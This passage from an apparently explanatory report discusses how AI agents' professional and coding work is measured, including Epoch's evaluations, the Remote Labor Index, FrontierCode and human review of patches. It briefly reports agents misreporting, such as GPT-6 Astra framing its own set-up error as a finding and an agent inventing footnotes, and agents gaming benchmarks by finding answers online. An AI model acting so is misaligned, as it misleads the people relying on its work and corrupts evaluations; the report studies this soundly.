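The same reasoning suggests that the 45-fold increase includes a lot of code of little value. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. Because research also needs computing power, doubling its speed would require each researcher to produce about 3.5 times as much, by a formula that Kwa cites. In his model, that corresponds to 3.5², or about 12 times the code. If the speed had less than doubled, 45 times as many lines were worth no more than 12 times as many old ones, so the average new line had at most about a quarter of the value of an old one. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures do not cover exactly the same months and the formulas are guesses.

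### Trials and company records compared

A randomised trial can show whether a tool caused a difference in productivity, but it takes a long time. METR's second trial ran for about half a year and produced no reliable estimate. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's code per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times its earlier level, so even a successful trial would have measured tools that the company had already replaced.

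Company records cover current tools but have no comparison group. Anthropic cannot observe what its engineers would have built in 2026 without Claude, and its staff, projects and computing power have all changed since 2024. It also has a strong interest in the answer because it sells Claude. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) traces the 90% figure to the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the business plan in that filing as centred on AI that improves itself. The line count may be accurate, but investors are likely to treat it as a measure of progress towards that plan.

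A large company could combine the strengths of randomised trials and company records. Microsoft gave some divisions access to Claude Code before others, and if it had chosen those divisions at random, comparing them with the rest would have been a randomised trial. Nobody would have had to work without AI, because the engineers still waiting already had Copilot in their editors. The trial would therefore have measured only what Claude Code adds to Copilot. Microsoft would also have had to list the work in advance, as METR did, or the teams with Claude Code could have looked more productive just by merging more and smaller changes.

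## Expert grading of agents on other professional work

Most professional work leaves no record as easy to count as lines of code or merged pull requests, and a market report or a floor plan comes without tests. An expert, or a program standing in for one, has to judge whether an agent's version is usable. Depending on how researchers set up the grading, recent models match human experts or produce no usable work.

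### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

*How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how Anson Ho, a senior researcher at the research institute Epoch AI, gave agents three of his regular tasks in February 2026. Claude Code built a working website for an economic model, but many of its predictions differed widely from the original's. ChatGPT Atlas, an agent that operates a web browser, copied an article to the newsletter site Substack but made up the footnotes. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from survey data, which Ho sent back twice with about forty comments in all. The revisions added the missing graphs and links, but so many small errors remained that he preferred to start from scratch.

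Epoch then built a larger evaluation, the Epoch Automation Reports, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

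Epoch's staff graded the results by hand, using a rubric of what they would expect from an employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the rubric's items. At 100%, Epoch could leave the task to the model. Hong and colleagues write that they would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

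The leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that required judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to follow, but the graph it designed was too crowded to make its point clear. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

Fable 5.1 did, however, usually produce an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the evaluation and now partly automates it in its daily work. This is evidence that the model is useful. Dropping the task also affects how to read the other results, because if Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail.

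### One task from start to finish

One of the research tasks was to run a pilot experiment (a small trial before a larger study) on other language models. GPT-6 Astra had to set their token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce. Models that reason at length can use up the budget before they reach an answer. Astra set the limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer.

Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Suppose the models would have answered 80% of the questions correctly if every run had finished. Out of 100 runs, 78 finish and about 62 are correct, so the reported accuracy is 18 points lower because of the token budget.

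Raising the limit and rerunning the experiment would fix the error, but to notice it, someone would have to look at the individual runs and ask why so many were empty. The work would have passed a test that checked whether the code ran and whether the percentages matched the data. A rubric could also have given it credit for a working experiment and a clear write-up. The main conclusion was still wrong, and a researcher who trusted it might have planned a larger study to explain a failure that the set-up had caused.

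### Two models with equal index scores

Epoch repeated the evaluation in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

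On Epoch's tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 35% of the rubric items and Fable 5.2 missed 18%, so whoever finished Astra's work would have had about twice as many faults to fix. Someone choosing between the models by their index scores would have expected them to be about equally useful, so the index was a poor predictor of usefulness for this kind of work.

In October, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, at 169 to 166, but the two were level on Epoch's tasks. In both rounds, then, the Claude model did better on Epoch's tasks than the index suggested. This makes chance a less likely explanation, although the two rounds came from the same organisation and probably shared many tasks.

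Another explanation is that a single score obscures differences between subjects. Lee split the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Epoch's tasks involve a good deal of code and probably little advanced mathematics. Most benchmarks also use answers that a program can check, whereas Epoch's graders considered judgement as well.

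Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, though they found it weak at software engineering. They made the tasks with 14 data suppliers. Companies that sell data for training and testing models have an interest in such results, because hard tasks suggest that models need more data. The ranking still suggests that Fable 5.2's lead on Epoch's tasks may not hold elsewhere.

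Across the research tasks in November, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and struggle to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model to check its own draft may not reveal that the draft is poor.

Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre, but their work did not meet the standard for Epoch's own employees. An organisation that already pays contractors for such analyses, and has an employee who checks them, might be able to use this work as it is.

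Epoch's results come from a single organisation with its own style and expectations, and its graders knew they were grading models, which may have made them stricter or more lenient. With only 11 tasks, a model that produced no acceptable work could still have a true success rate as high as about 28% on similar tasks. The 17-point gap is also uncertain. If the difference between two models typically varies by 25 points from task to task, the average over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so 17 points is only just more than chance would usually produce.

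It would also help to know how employees' first drafts score on the same rubric. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already merged, so people may often miss a standard that sounds basic.

### Partial credit and usable deliverables

The figures of 65% and 82% measure partial credit, the average share of criteria that a piece of work meets. Another measure is the share of deliverables that are usable as they stand. Suppose two agents each write ten reports. The first meets every criterion in eight reports and none in the other two. The second meets 80% of the criteria in every report. Both earn 80% partial credit, but the first has written eight usable reports and the second has written none.

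If a deliverable has n essential criteria, and an agent meets each one independently with probability p, then:

P(usable) = pⁿ

With ten criteria, an agent that meets 65% of them on average produces usable work 1.3% of the time. An agent that meets 82% produces usable work about 14% of the time. A 17-point gap in partial credit can therefore mean a tenfold difference in how often the work is usable, even though both agents fail most of the time.

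Real criteria are not independent, because an agent that misunderstands a brief will fail many of them at once. Its other deliverables must then be better to give the same average, so the usable share is usually higher than the formula suggests. Some criteria are also optional. Hong and colleagues add that models may earn partial credit on the easier items, so a score of 65% does not mean a model is 65% of the way to doing the job.

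The share of work graded as usable depends on what the criteria include. In one case from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, a client called Anna plans to sell her condo and asks whether October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. She moved out in August 2024. American homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from taxable income if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly concluded that both dates met this condition, but it did not mention that Anna would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027, which could cost her a great deal if the sale was delayed.

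A grader who checked only the answer to Anna's question would give the agent full marks, but a careful tax adviser would add the deadline before sending the reply. Surge AI sells data to AI developers, so it benefits from showing where agents fall short, but readers can easily verify the omission from the dates.

### Comparing agents with paid professionals

The Remote Labor Index counts usable deliverables and gives no partial credit. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, built it with Scale AI, which sells data to AI developers. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects that professionals had completed on Upwork, a website for freelance work, including product design, architecture, video and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200.

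Three trained evaluators, not a paying client, compare each agent deliverable with the professional's. They decide by majority whether it meets the brief at least as well, so that a "reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this figure gives little information about whether they agree on which projects pass. The best agent at launch passed 2.5% of the projects, and two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Epoch, which reviews other groups' benchmarks, labels this one "Not enough info" on its page *Remote Labor Index*.

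Automation rates have risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from a best score of 2.5% less than eight months earlier. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, compared with about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) attributes the November figures to Anthropic, which sells two of the three models.

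Better elicitation explains part of the rise. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also criticised each deliverable, and the agent doing the project revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The new scores are probably closer to what a determined user could get, but they don't show how much the models alone improved.

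The faults have changed as well. Early agents often left out files, cut videos short or delivered work that looked amateurish. In a later project, a client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier attempts, but the evaluators would not accept it as finished work because, up close, the prongs around the stone were crudely rounded.

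The time a professional needs for a project does not predict whether an agent will succeed at it. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. METR's time horizons depend on longer tasks being harder, so they do not apply to this mix of work.

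OpenAI's GDPval also compares agents with professionals. Experts see a model's deliverable and a human's without knowing which is which, and judge which is better. According to Ho's February article, GPT-5.2 performed on par with industry experts on GDPval. The same model passed 2.5% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index.

Both benchmarks use a professional's work as the standard, so a stricter threshold is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The tasks probably matter more. GDPval mostly asks for documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many freelance projects need design or video software that agents use poorly. Even the freelance projects are simpler than a job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect agents to become more useful in practice as they improve on both benchmarks. But they think high scores would not imply that agents could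 automate a profession, because the tasks are too self-contained.

A blind comparison prevents prejudice against AI, but it measures preference, so one report still wins even if both contain a serious error. A newer version, GDPval-AA v2, reports Elo ratings, which come from comparing competitors in pairs. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1861. On the usual Elo scale, a competitor with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons. The rating can show which model produces better work, but not how many deliverables a client could use.

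Agents' Last Exam relies on automated scoring instead of experts' verdicts. Snorkel AI lists 122 reference tasks from 55 sub-industries in version 1.1. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley co-lead the project, and Snorkel AI, which sells data to AI developers, helped fund it. In July, The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported that popular models scored below 25% in a Berkeley study of more than 50 industries. The study fits the description of Agents' Last Exam. The models it tested are older than the ones in Epoch's November report.

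As with coding tests, automated scoring may reject good work, since two good consultants might write different reports. The choice of fields also affects the average score. Kan and colleagues criticise both GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. They would instead focus on work valuable enough to justify the price of the best models. A company deciding where to use agents needs results for its own kind of work more than either benchmark's average.

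The table shows how much the meaning of a score differs between the four designs.

| Evaluation | Who or what grades | What the score counts | A result from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch's staff | Share of rubric items met | Fable 5.2: about 82%, but no task met the full standard |
| Remote Labor Index | Three trained evaluators | Share of projects at least as good as the professional's | Fable 5.2: 41.3% |
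| GDPval | Experts who do not know which work is human | Preference between a model's work and a human's | GPT-5.2: parity with experts |
| Agents' Last Exam | Automated scoring | Score on long professional tasks | Popular models in July: below 25% |

Fable 5.2 appears twice, with results from the same month. It met 82% of the requirements by one measure, finished two-fifths of the projects by another, and completed none of the tasks by a third. The tasks differ, so the grading standard cannot explain all of the variation. But using the 82% as the share of jobs the model can do would greatly overstate its ability.

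### An AI judge and human judges on the same work

Isolating the effect of the grader requires having different graders judge the same deliverables. The Center for AI Safety did this when it tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge was an agent that opened both deliverables in the appropriate programs and decided whether a client would accept the model's version. The researchers adjusted the judge's threshold until its acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then used it on two newer models.

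| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge accepted nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as people did, and more than twice as much of Opus 4.8's. It still ranked the models in almost the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A team could use such a judge to compare models, but not to estimate how much of their work a client would accept. The judge also has to be matched to people more than once, because its threshold stopped working when the models improved.

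One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The client had asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch this. Agents are still poor at operating 3D software, so an AI judge is likely to miss the fault for the same reason that the agent could not build the room properly.

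OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval has a smaller problem of the same kind. It agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another, and OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for human graders.

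## Benchmarks that grade readiness to merge, and how to add a human review step

The AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried could rank models, but it accepted two or three times as much of their work as people did. Some coding benchmarks that grade whether a patch is fit to merge also use models as judges, but for narrower questions, and they use ordinary programs wherever possible. A team that doubts such a score can instead have people review a random sample of the patches that passed its tests.

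### How FrontierCode scores a patch

Cognition released FrontierCode in June 2026 to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's patch. Lu and colleagues report that more than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks for 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The agent gets the project's guidelines on tests, formatting and style, and a task description about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. It has to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

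The criteria for each task cover six dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Main way of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Does the patch solve the problem? | Tests, adapted to the agent's design if necessary |
| Regression safety | Does the existing code still work? | A command that must finish without an error |
| Mechanical cleanliness | Does the code build and pass the style checks? | A command that must finish without an error |
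| Test correctness | Do the agent's own tests capture the intended behaviour? | Running them on the old code |
| Scope | Does the patch change only what it needs to? | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with a model's help |
| Code quality | Does the code follow the project's conventions and read clearly? | A model reads the diff |

The maintainer marks each criterion as blocking or non-blocking. A blocking criterion is one whose failure would stop a merge, and it may concern speed or scope as well as correctness. Non-blocking criteria cover matters such as readability. Each criterion also has a weight, and the score is:

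score = 0 if the patch fails any blocking criterion; otherwise, weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight

Suppose the maintainer of the library program gives the blocking criteria a total weight of 70 and three non-blocking criteria a weight of 10 each. A patch that meets all the blocking criteria and two of the others scores 90%. A well-written patch scores zero if it copies members' details into a log, because that fails a blocking criterion. FrontierCode also reports a pass rate, the share of patches that meet every blocking criterion, so the first patch counts as a full pass.

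### Checks on the agent's tests, scope and design

FrontierCode runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail. Many of the merged performance fixes described earlier had tests that would not have met this condition. The check takes little compute and needs no model. A poor test can still get through, because any test that calls a newly added function will fail on the old code, whatever else it checks.

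The scope check limits which files the patch may touch, how many lines it may change and how much the code may grow. A model can also check that the edits stay within a given part of the code, such as one function. In the library example, a limit on growth might have caught the copied formatting code. But each limit depends on the maintainer's guess at how big a good solution is, and a tight limit will reject the patch of an agent that correctly found a wider problem.

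Many sound patches fail because the tests rely on names the agent was not given, as when the Pylint tests import `get_annotation`. To avoid this, FrontierCode uses a tool called mutagent, in which a language model edits the reference tests, or sometimes the application code, to fit the agent's function names and error messages. The tests then run as usual. The benchmark can therefore accept designs that the maintainer never thought of. However, the model could hide a real fault, for instance by changing an expected value when it should have changed only a name. Lu and colleagues report no separate error rate for this step.

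Version 2.0, released in October, puts more emphasis on thoroughness, which Cognition defines as meeting conditions that an agent should infer from the request and the code. In one example, the request describes a bug in one part of the code, and the same bug exists in a parallel part. The agent's library patch would fail a criterion like this because it left the address labels and reminder letters crashing. Thoroughness can conflict with scope, since one maintainer may want every instance of a bug fixed at once while another would prefer a separate pull request for each. The agent has to guess which approach the maintainer prefers.

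### Two patches that behave the same

One of the published tasks comes from jsonschema, a C++ project. The agent has to write a helper called `LOG_WARNING()` that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and always prints it to standard error, the channel that programs use for error messages. It then has to use the helper for every warning in the code. Some warnings are several lines long, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently handled these in a way that fails a blocking criterion. In simplified form, the two versions are:

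```cpp
// What the maintainer requires
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";

// What Claude Opus 4.8 wrote
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

`std::cerr` writes directly to standard error. Both versions print the same text in the same place, so no test of the output can distinguish them. If somebody later changed the helper to write warnings to a file, the maintainer's version would send the whole message there, but the agent's would send only the first line to the file and still print the second on the screen.

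The criterion is fair, since the request was to use the helper for every warning and the agent's second line bypasses it. The penalty is harsher than in an ordinary review, where a maintainer would leave one comment and the agent could correct the lines in a minute or two. Here the patch scores zero, the same as one that doesn't compile, because FrontierCode measures whether the first submission is mergeable, not how much work remains.

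### Scores at launch and since

Cognition runs each model five times at each reasoning effort setting, which controls how long the model thinks, and reports the average score for the setting with the highest average. The benchmark's first version had three nested sets: Diamond (the 50 hardest tasks), Main (the 100 hardest) and Extended (all 150). Claude Opus 4.8 led at launch with 13.4% on Diamond, 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended.

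| Version | Tasks | Leading scores |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, June 2026 | Diamond | Claude Opus 4.8: 13.4%; GPT-5.5: 6.3%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 4.7% |
| 1.1 | Main | Claude Opus 5.5: 54.6%; GPT-6 Astra: 53.3%; Claude Fable 5.1: 50.9% |
| 2.0 | Revised set with larger changes | Claude Fable 5.2: 49.1%; Claude Opus 5.5: 45.5%; GPT-6 Astra: 42.8%; Gemini 4 Carbon: 41.1% |

In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) reports that the figures for Fable 5.2 and Carbon come from Anthropic's launch material.

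Scores from different versions of FrontierCode are not comparable. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on Main at launch and 46.5% under version 1.1. Version 2.0 then added 43% more blocking criteria, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in 1.1. Even within a version, models run in different harnesses. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin among them.

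The most expensive setting also doesn't always score best. On version 2.0, Fable 5.2 at high effort scored nearly the same as Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, but cost an average of $6.72 per task rather than $12.82. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did one setting below that. A user who runs it at maximum effort would pay more and get fewer mergeable patches than the leaderboard suggests.

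### Whether the scores match maintainers' decisions

Lu and colleagues write that a project would approve any pull request that meets its task's criteria. Their quality control gives this claim some support. Each task's author first tried to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete patch. The author then wrote a valid solution unlike the reference one to see if the criteria would reject it, and also wrote four solutions of differing quality to check that the scores separated them. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher reviewed every task, and researchers solved a random subset of the tasks.

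These checks make it likely that a task reflects its author's judgement. They are weaker evidence that another of the project's maintainers would agree, because the author chose both the criteria and the trial solutions. Lu and colleagues report no comparison with real merge decisions or with the judgements of maintainers who had not helped write the tasks.

Cognition also reports no human baseline, which METR's experiment showed to be important. In 60% of the original tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, so Cognition could get a baseline with little extra work by scoring those merged changes against the same criteria. If many of them got zero, FrontierCode's standard would be stricter than the projects' own.

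Cognition's main accuracy claim, based on its own measurement, is an 81% reduction in grading errors. Its launch post applies this figure in one place to false positives (wrong patches that the grader accepts) compared with SWE-bench Pro, and in another to all misclassifications compared with other leading benchmarks. The absolute improvement depends on the starting rate. If SWE-bench Pro accepts 8.5% of wrong patches, as Datacurve estimated, an 81% reduction would bring that to 1.6%.

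Outsiders cannot easily check FrontierCode because Cognition keeps its tasks private. This protects the tasks from contamination, but it also meant that Berndt and colleagues had to leave FrontierCode out of their analysis of task data. They regard its rubric as a good starting point and say that researchers still need to establish whether rubric scores measure code quality. They plan to investigate whether static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it, could replace some of the model's judgements.

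Errors by the model that grades code quality matter most on blocking criteria. Suppose a model grades five blocking criteria for a task and wrongly fails a sound patch on each one 3% of the time. If the errors are independent, the patch passes all five with probability 0.97⁵, or about 0.86, so 14% of sound patches score zero. A model can also interpret a rubric differently from a person. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which grades agents on tasks taken from real use, first gave its judging agent the same rubric as its human annotators. The agent's scores did not match the human ones closely enough, so it needed separate scoring instructions.

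Some evidence from practical use supports FrontierCode's scores. In July, Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had scored about 30% on the benchmark's hardest tasks, compared with around 10% for the previous Opus model. Cognition's engineers, who try each new model on a day of real work, agreed that this one was much better. Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research, said that they often disagree with benchmark gains, and that "we trust no eval". This is one case, though, and it comes from a customer story published by the company that sells the model.

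Cognition also trains its own models. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), several of whom also built FrontierCode, describe in *SWE-1.7* how they applied the benchmark's principles to training. Their training raised the base model's score by 12.2 points on FrontierCode 1.1, 8.8 on Terminal-Bench and 4.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Any proxy becomes less reliable once developers train towards it, so the larger gain on FrontierCode may mean that the model learned to write better code, as intended, or that it learned its developers' particular idea of better code.

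The next model, SWE-2, allows a partial check. Cognition trained it from another company's model, Kimi K3, and its lead over Kimi K3 was 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and 6.2 on 2.0, so the benefit of the training carried over to the new version. That makes it less likely that SWE-2 was fitted too closely to the older tasks, although it ranked third on 1.1 and sixth on 2.0 among the eight models that Cognition lists under both versions. The older benchmark may have stopped separating strong models, since Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) puts SWE-2 within four points of GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 1.1 but about 31 points behind on Terminal-Bench 4. Cognition also published the less flattering ranking itself, which counts in its favour.

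A direct test of FrontierCode would need maintainers who had not written its criteria. They could review 60 patches that met every blocking criterion and 60 that failed at least one, without being told which were which. If they accepted 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, the criteria would be a good substitute for review. If the rates were 60% and 40%, the criteria would mostly reflect the tastes of the maintainers who wrote them.

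### SWE-Atlas and similar benchmarks

SWE-Atlas covers parts of the job that FrontierCode leaves out. Of its 284 tasks, 124 involve answering questions about a codebase, 90 involve writing tests and 70 involve restructuring code without changing what it does. Three experts independently review each task. The agent passes only if it meets every mandatory item in the rubric and passes any automated checks. Some optional items provide comments on quality but do not count towards passing, whereas FrontierCode gives partial credit for such items. The meaning of a pass is therefore clearer in SWE-Atlas, but it does not measure how good the best answers are.

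*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) has 100 tasks written by engineers who know the code. It also gives zero to changes that nobody should merge, and it caps the score of a patch that lacks something essential. Among seven leading models, the highest and lowest scores are 35 points apart. An independent audit of the benchmark's graders is planned but not yet done.

All these benchmarks assume that the agent should produce something. *sudo L7* (2026) points out that FrontierCode's criteria judge the patch, while the right output is sometimes no code at all. In public repositories, projects closed many of the agents' bug fixes because the fixes were no longer needed, and a grader cannot detect this from the patch alone.

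### Setting up a human review

A team can ask its own maintainers to review some of the agent's work to find out what they would accept. METR's experiment is a model for this, and most companies could run a smaller version.

The team first runs the tests, then draws a random sample from the patches that passed. Choosing by hand can bias the sample toward patches that are quick to read or impressive to show. If the agent made several attempts at each task, the team should draw only one per task, since patches for the same issue tend to have the same faults. It also helps to add perhaps 20 patches that failed, in case the tests are rejecting good work.

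Someone who is not reviewing then removes bot names, branch names and phrases such as "Generated with Claude Code", and mixes in human patches for similar issues. The human patches should be the versions first submitted, because later revisions would give them an advantage that the agent's patches did not get. After giving their verdicts, the reviewers can guess whether a person or an agent wrote each patch. If they guess much better than chance, the verdicts may partly reflect their opinions of AI.

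At least two people should review each patch, or each of a random subset, without seeing the other's verdict. The share of patches on which they agree needs correcting for luck. Suppose each accepts 60% of 60 patches. Two people who accepted 60% at random would agree on 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. If the reviewers agree on 48 of the 60, or 80%, a common measure called Cohen's kappa is:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

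A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. At 0.58, the reviewers share a standard but apply it differently in a fair number of cases, and the team should look at those 12 patches before trusting any average. In *Trace2Eval*, a third annotator settled the final scores after reading the work and the first two annotators' scores and reasons. This is a sensible way to settle scores, but the third opinion is not independent, so it should not count towards the measure of agreement.

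For every rejected patch, the reviewer should record the reason and estimate how many minutes a repair would take. Repairing a few patches and timing the work would be better. The team needs to decide beforehand how many minutes count as substantial work. It also has to set the number of revisions, for instance one round of comments followed by a second verdict from the same reviewer. Otherwise a patient reviewer will allow more revisions and accept more patches than a busy one, which will look like a difference between agents. The team should report acceptance before and after revision separately.

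The review can also continue after the merge. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) argues that evaluations should follow agents' code to see whether it stays secure and maintainable. A team that keeps its reviewers' verdicts can check three or six months later whether the patches the reviewers liked needed fewer fixes than the others.

### Reading the agent's logs

An agent's log, which records every command it ran and every result it received, can reveal problems that are invisible in the finished work. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They found such problems by searching the logs from four of the benchmarks with the help of a language model.

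Some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets, and found the answers there instead of solving the task. In a test of booking flights, agents charged the wrong credit card. The logs also showed mistakes by the people running the tests. One harness gave the agent access to data it should not have seen, and Kapoor and colleagues discarded the results from that harness. Another benchmark included an instruction not to guess, and models such as Claude Opus 4.1 withheld correct answers they had found because they were not certain of them. These models are from 2025, but the same kinds of fault can occur with any model.

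Logs matter particularly for coding tasks based on old public issues. Cursor warns that open internet access can let agents find the known fix, which changes what the score means. Reviewing the patch will not reveal that the agent copied it, and the reviewer will probably be impressed by a fix that a maintainer has already approved. FrontierCode 1.1 scores a run zero if the agent consulted a source containing the solution, but allows ordinary use of the internet.

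Few people could read every log. The runs in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard averaged about 115,000 tokens (pieces of text, mostly shorter than a word), as long as many novels, although some of that text is probably repeated. A model can search all the logs for suspicious steps, and a person can check what it flags and read a few other logs at random. The reviewers should give their verdicts before they see a log, because the log reveals that an agent wrote the patch.

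### A worked example

Suppose an agent attempts 500 tasks and passes the tests on 400. Reviewers read 60 of those 400 patches, chosen at random, and accept 36. Let p be the pass rate and a the acceptance rate among the reviewed patches:

mergeable share = p × a = 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%

Both rates are estimates. If N is the number of tasks and n the number of patches reviewed, the standard error is the square root of:

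p² × a(1 − a)/n + a² × p(1 − p)/N

The first part comes from the review and equals 0.64 × 0.004, or 0.00256. The second comes from the choice of tasks and equals 0.36 × 0.00032, or about 0.00012. Their sum is 0.00268, and its square root gives a standard error of 5.2 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 10 points and a 95% interval from 38% to 58%.

The review accounts for about 96% of the variance under the square root, so running 1,000 tasks instead of 500 would narrow the margin by only a tenth of a point. Even so, the 60 reviews are enough to show that the agent can deliver usable work on fewer than 80% of tasks, the share many people would infer from the test score.

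The estimate counts every failed patch as unusable. If reviewers also read 20 failed patches and accept one, the agent's failures add roughly 0.2 × 0.05, or one percentage point, for a total of 49%. This addition hardly matters here, but it would matter if the tests were as strict as those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

The other records from the review can be used to measure the same agent in different ways. Suppose nine of the 24 rejected patches need less than ten minutes' repair, which the team had decided not to count as substantial. Then 45 of the 60 patches are deployable, and the estimate for all tasks rises from 48% to 60%. If the agent instead gets one round of comments, and the reviewers accept half of the 24 on a second reading, 48 of the 60 are accepted, and the estimate is 64%. This requires 84 reviews instead of 60.

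### What more reviews buy

The table shows the margin for larger and smaller samples if the acceptance rate stays at 60%. It assumes one person needs 20 minutes per patch.

| Patches reviewed | 95% interval for the mergeable share | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34% to 62% | 10 hours |
| 60 | 38% to 58% | 20 hours |
| 120 | 41% to 55% | 40 hours |
| 240 | 43% to 53% | 80 hours |
| 400 (all that passed) | 44% to 52% | 133 hours |

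Reviewing 60 patches instead of 30 takes ten more hours and narrows the margin of error by four points, while going from 240 to 400 takes 53 more hours and narrows it by one point. For a decision such as whether to let an agent handle routine bugs, 60 to 120 reviews are usually enough.

A team that cares about how an agent compares with human developers should review about as many human patches as agent patches, because a small human sample makes the comparison less precise. If reviewers accept 15 of 20 human patches, or 75%, the agent's 60% acceptance rate is 80% of the human rate, with a margin of error of about 26 points. If they accept 45 of 60 human patches, the margin falls to 20 points. Two people reviewing 60 of each would need 80 hours in total, which would cost $12,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid developers in its 2025 trial.

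Choosing between two agents is harder still. If the team reviews 60 passing patches from each, and maintainers accept about 48% of both agents' patches, chance can produce a difference of up to 14 points. The team would need to review nearly 400 from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 60% and 50%. Giving both agents the same tasks reduces this number somewhat, because a hard task then lowers both rates.

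A model judge can reduce the amount of human review needed, provided that people correct it. Suppose a judge grades all 400 passing patches and accepts 300, or 75%. People also review 60 of these patches. The judge accepted 45 of the 60, while people accepted 36 of those 45 and none of the other 15. The judge's acceptance rate is therefore 15 points too high, and subtracting 15 from 75 gives 60%, the same estimate as before. The margin of error on the mergeable share falls from 10 points to 8, as if people had reviewed 100 patches without the judge. The margin shrinks because the human reviews are only needed to estimate the judge's error, which here varies less from patch to patch than the human verdicts do.

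The judge stops helping if it disagrees with people on more than about a quarter of the patches. The team also has to measure the correction again for each new model.

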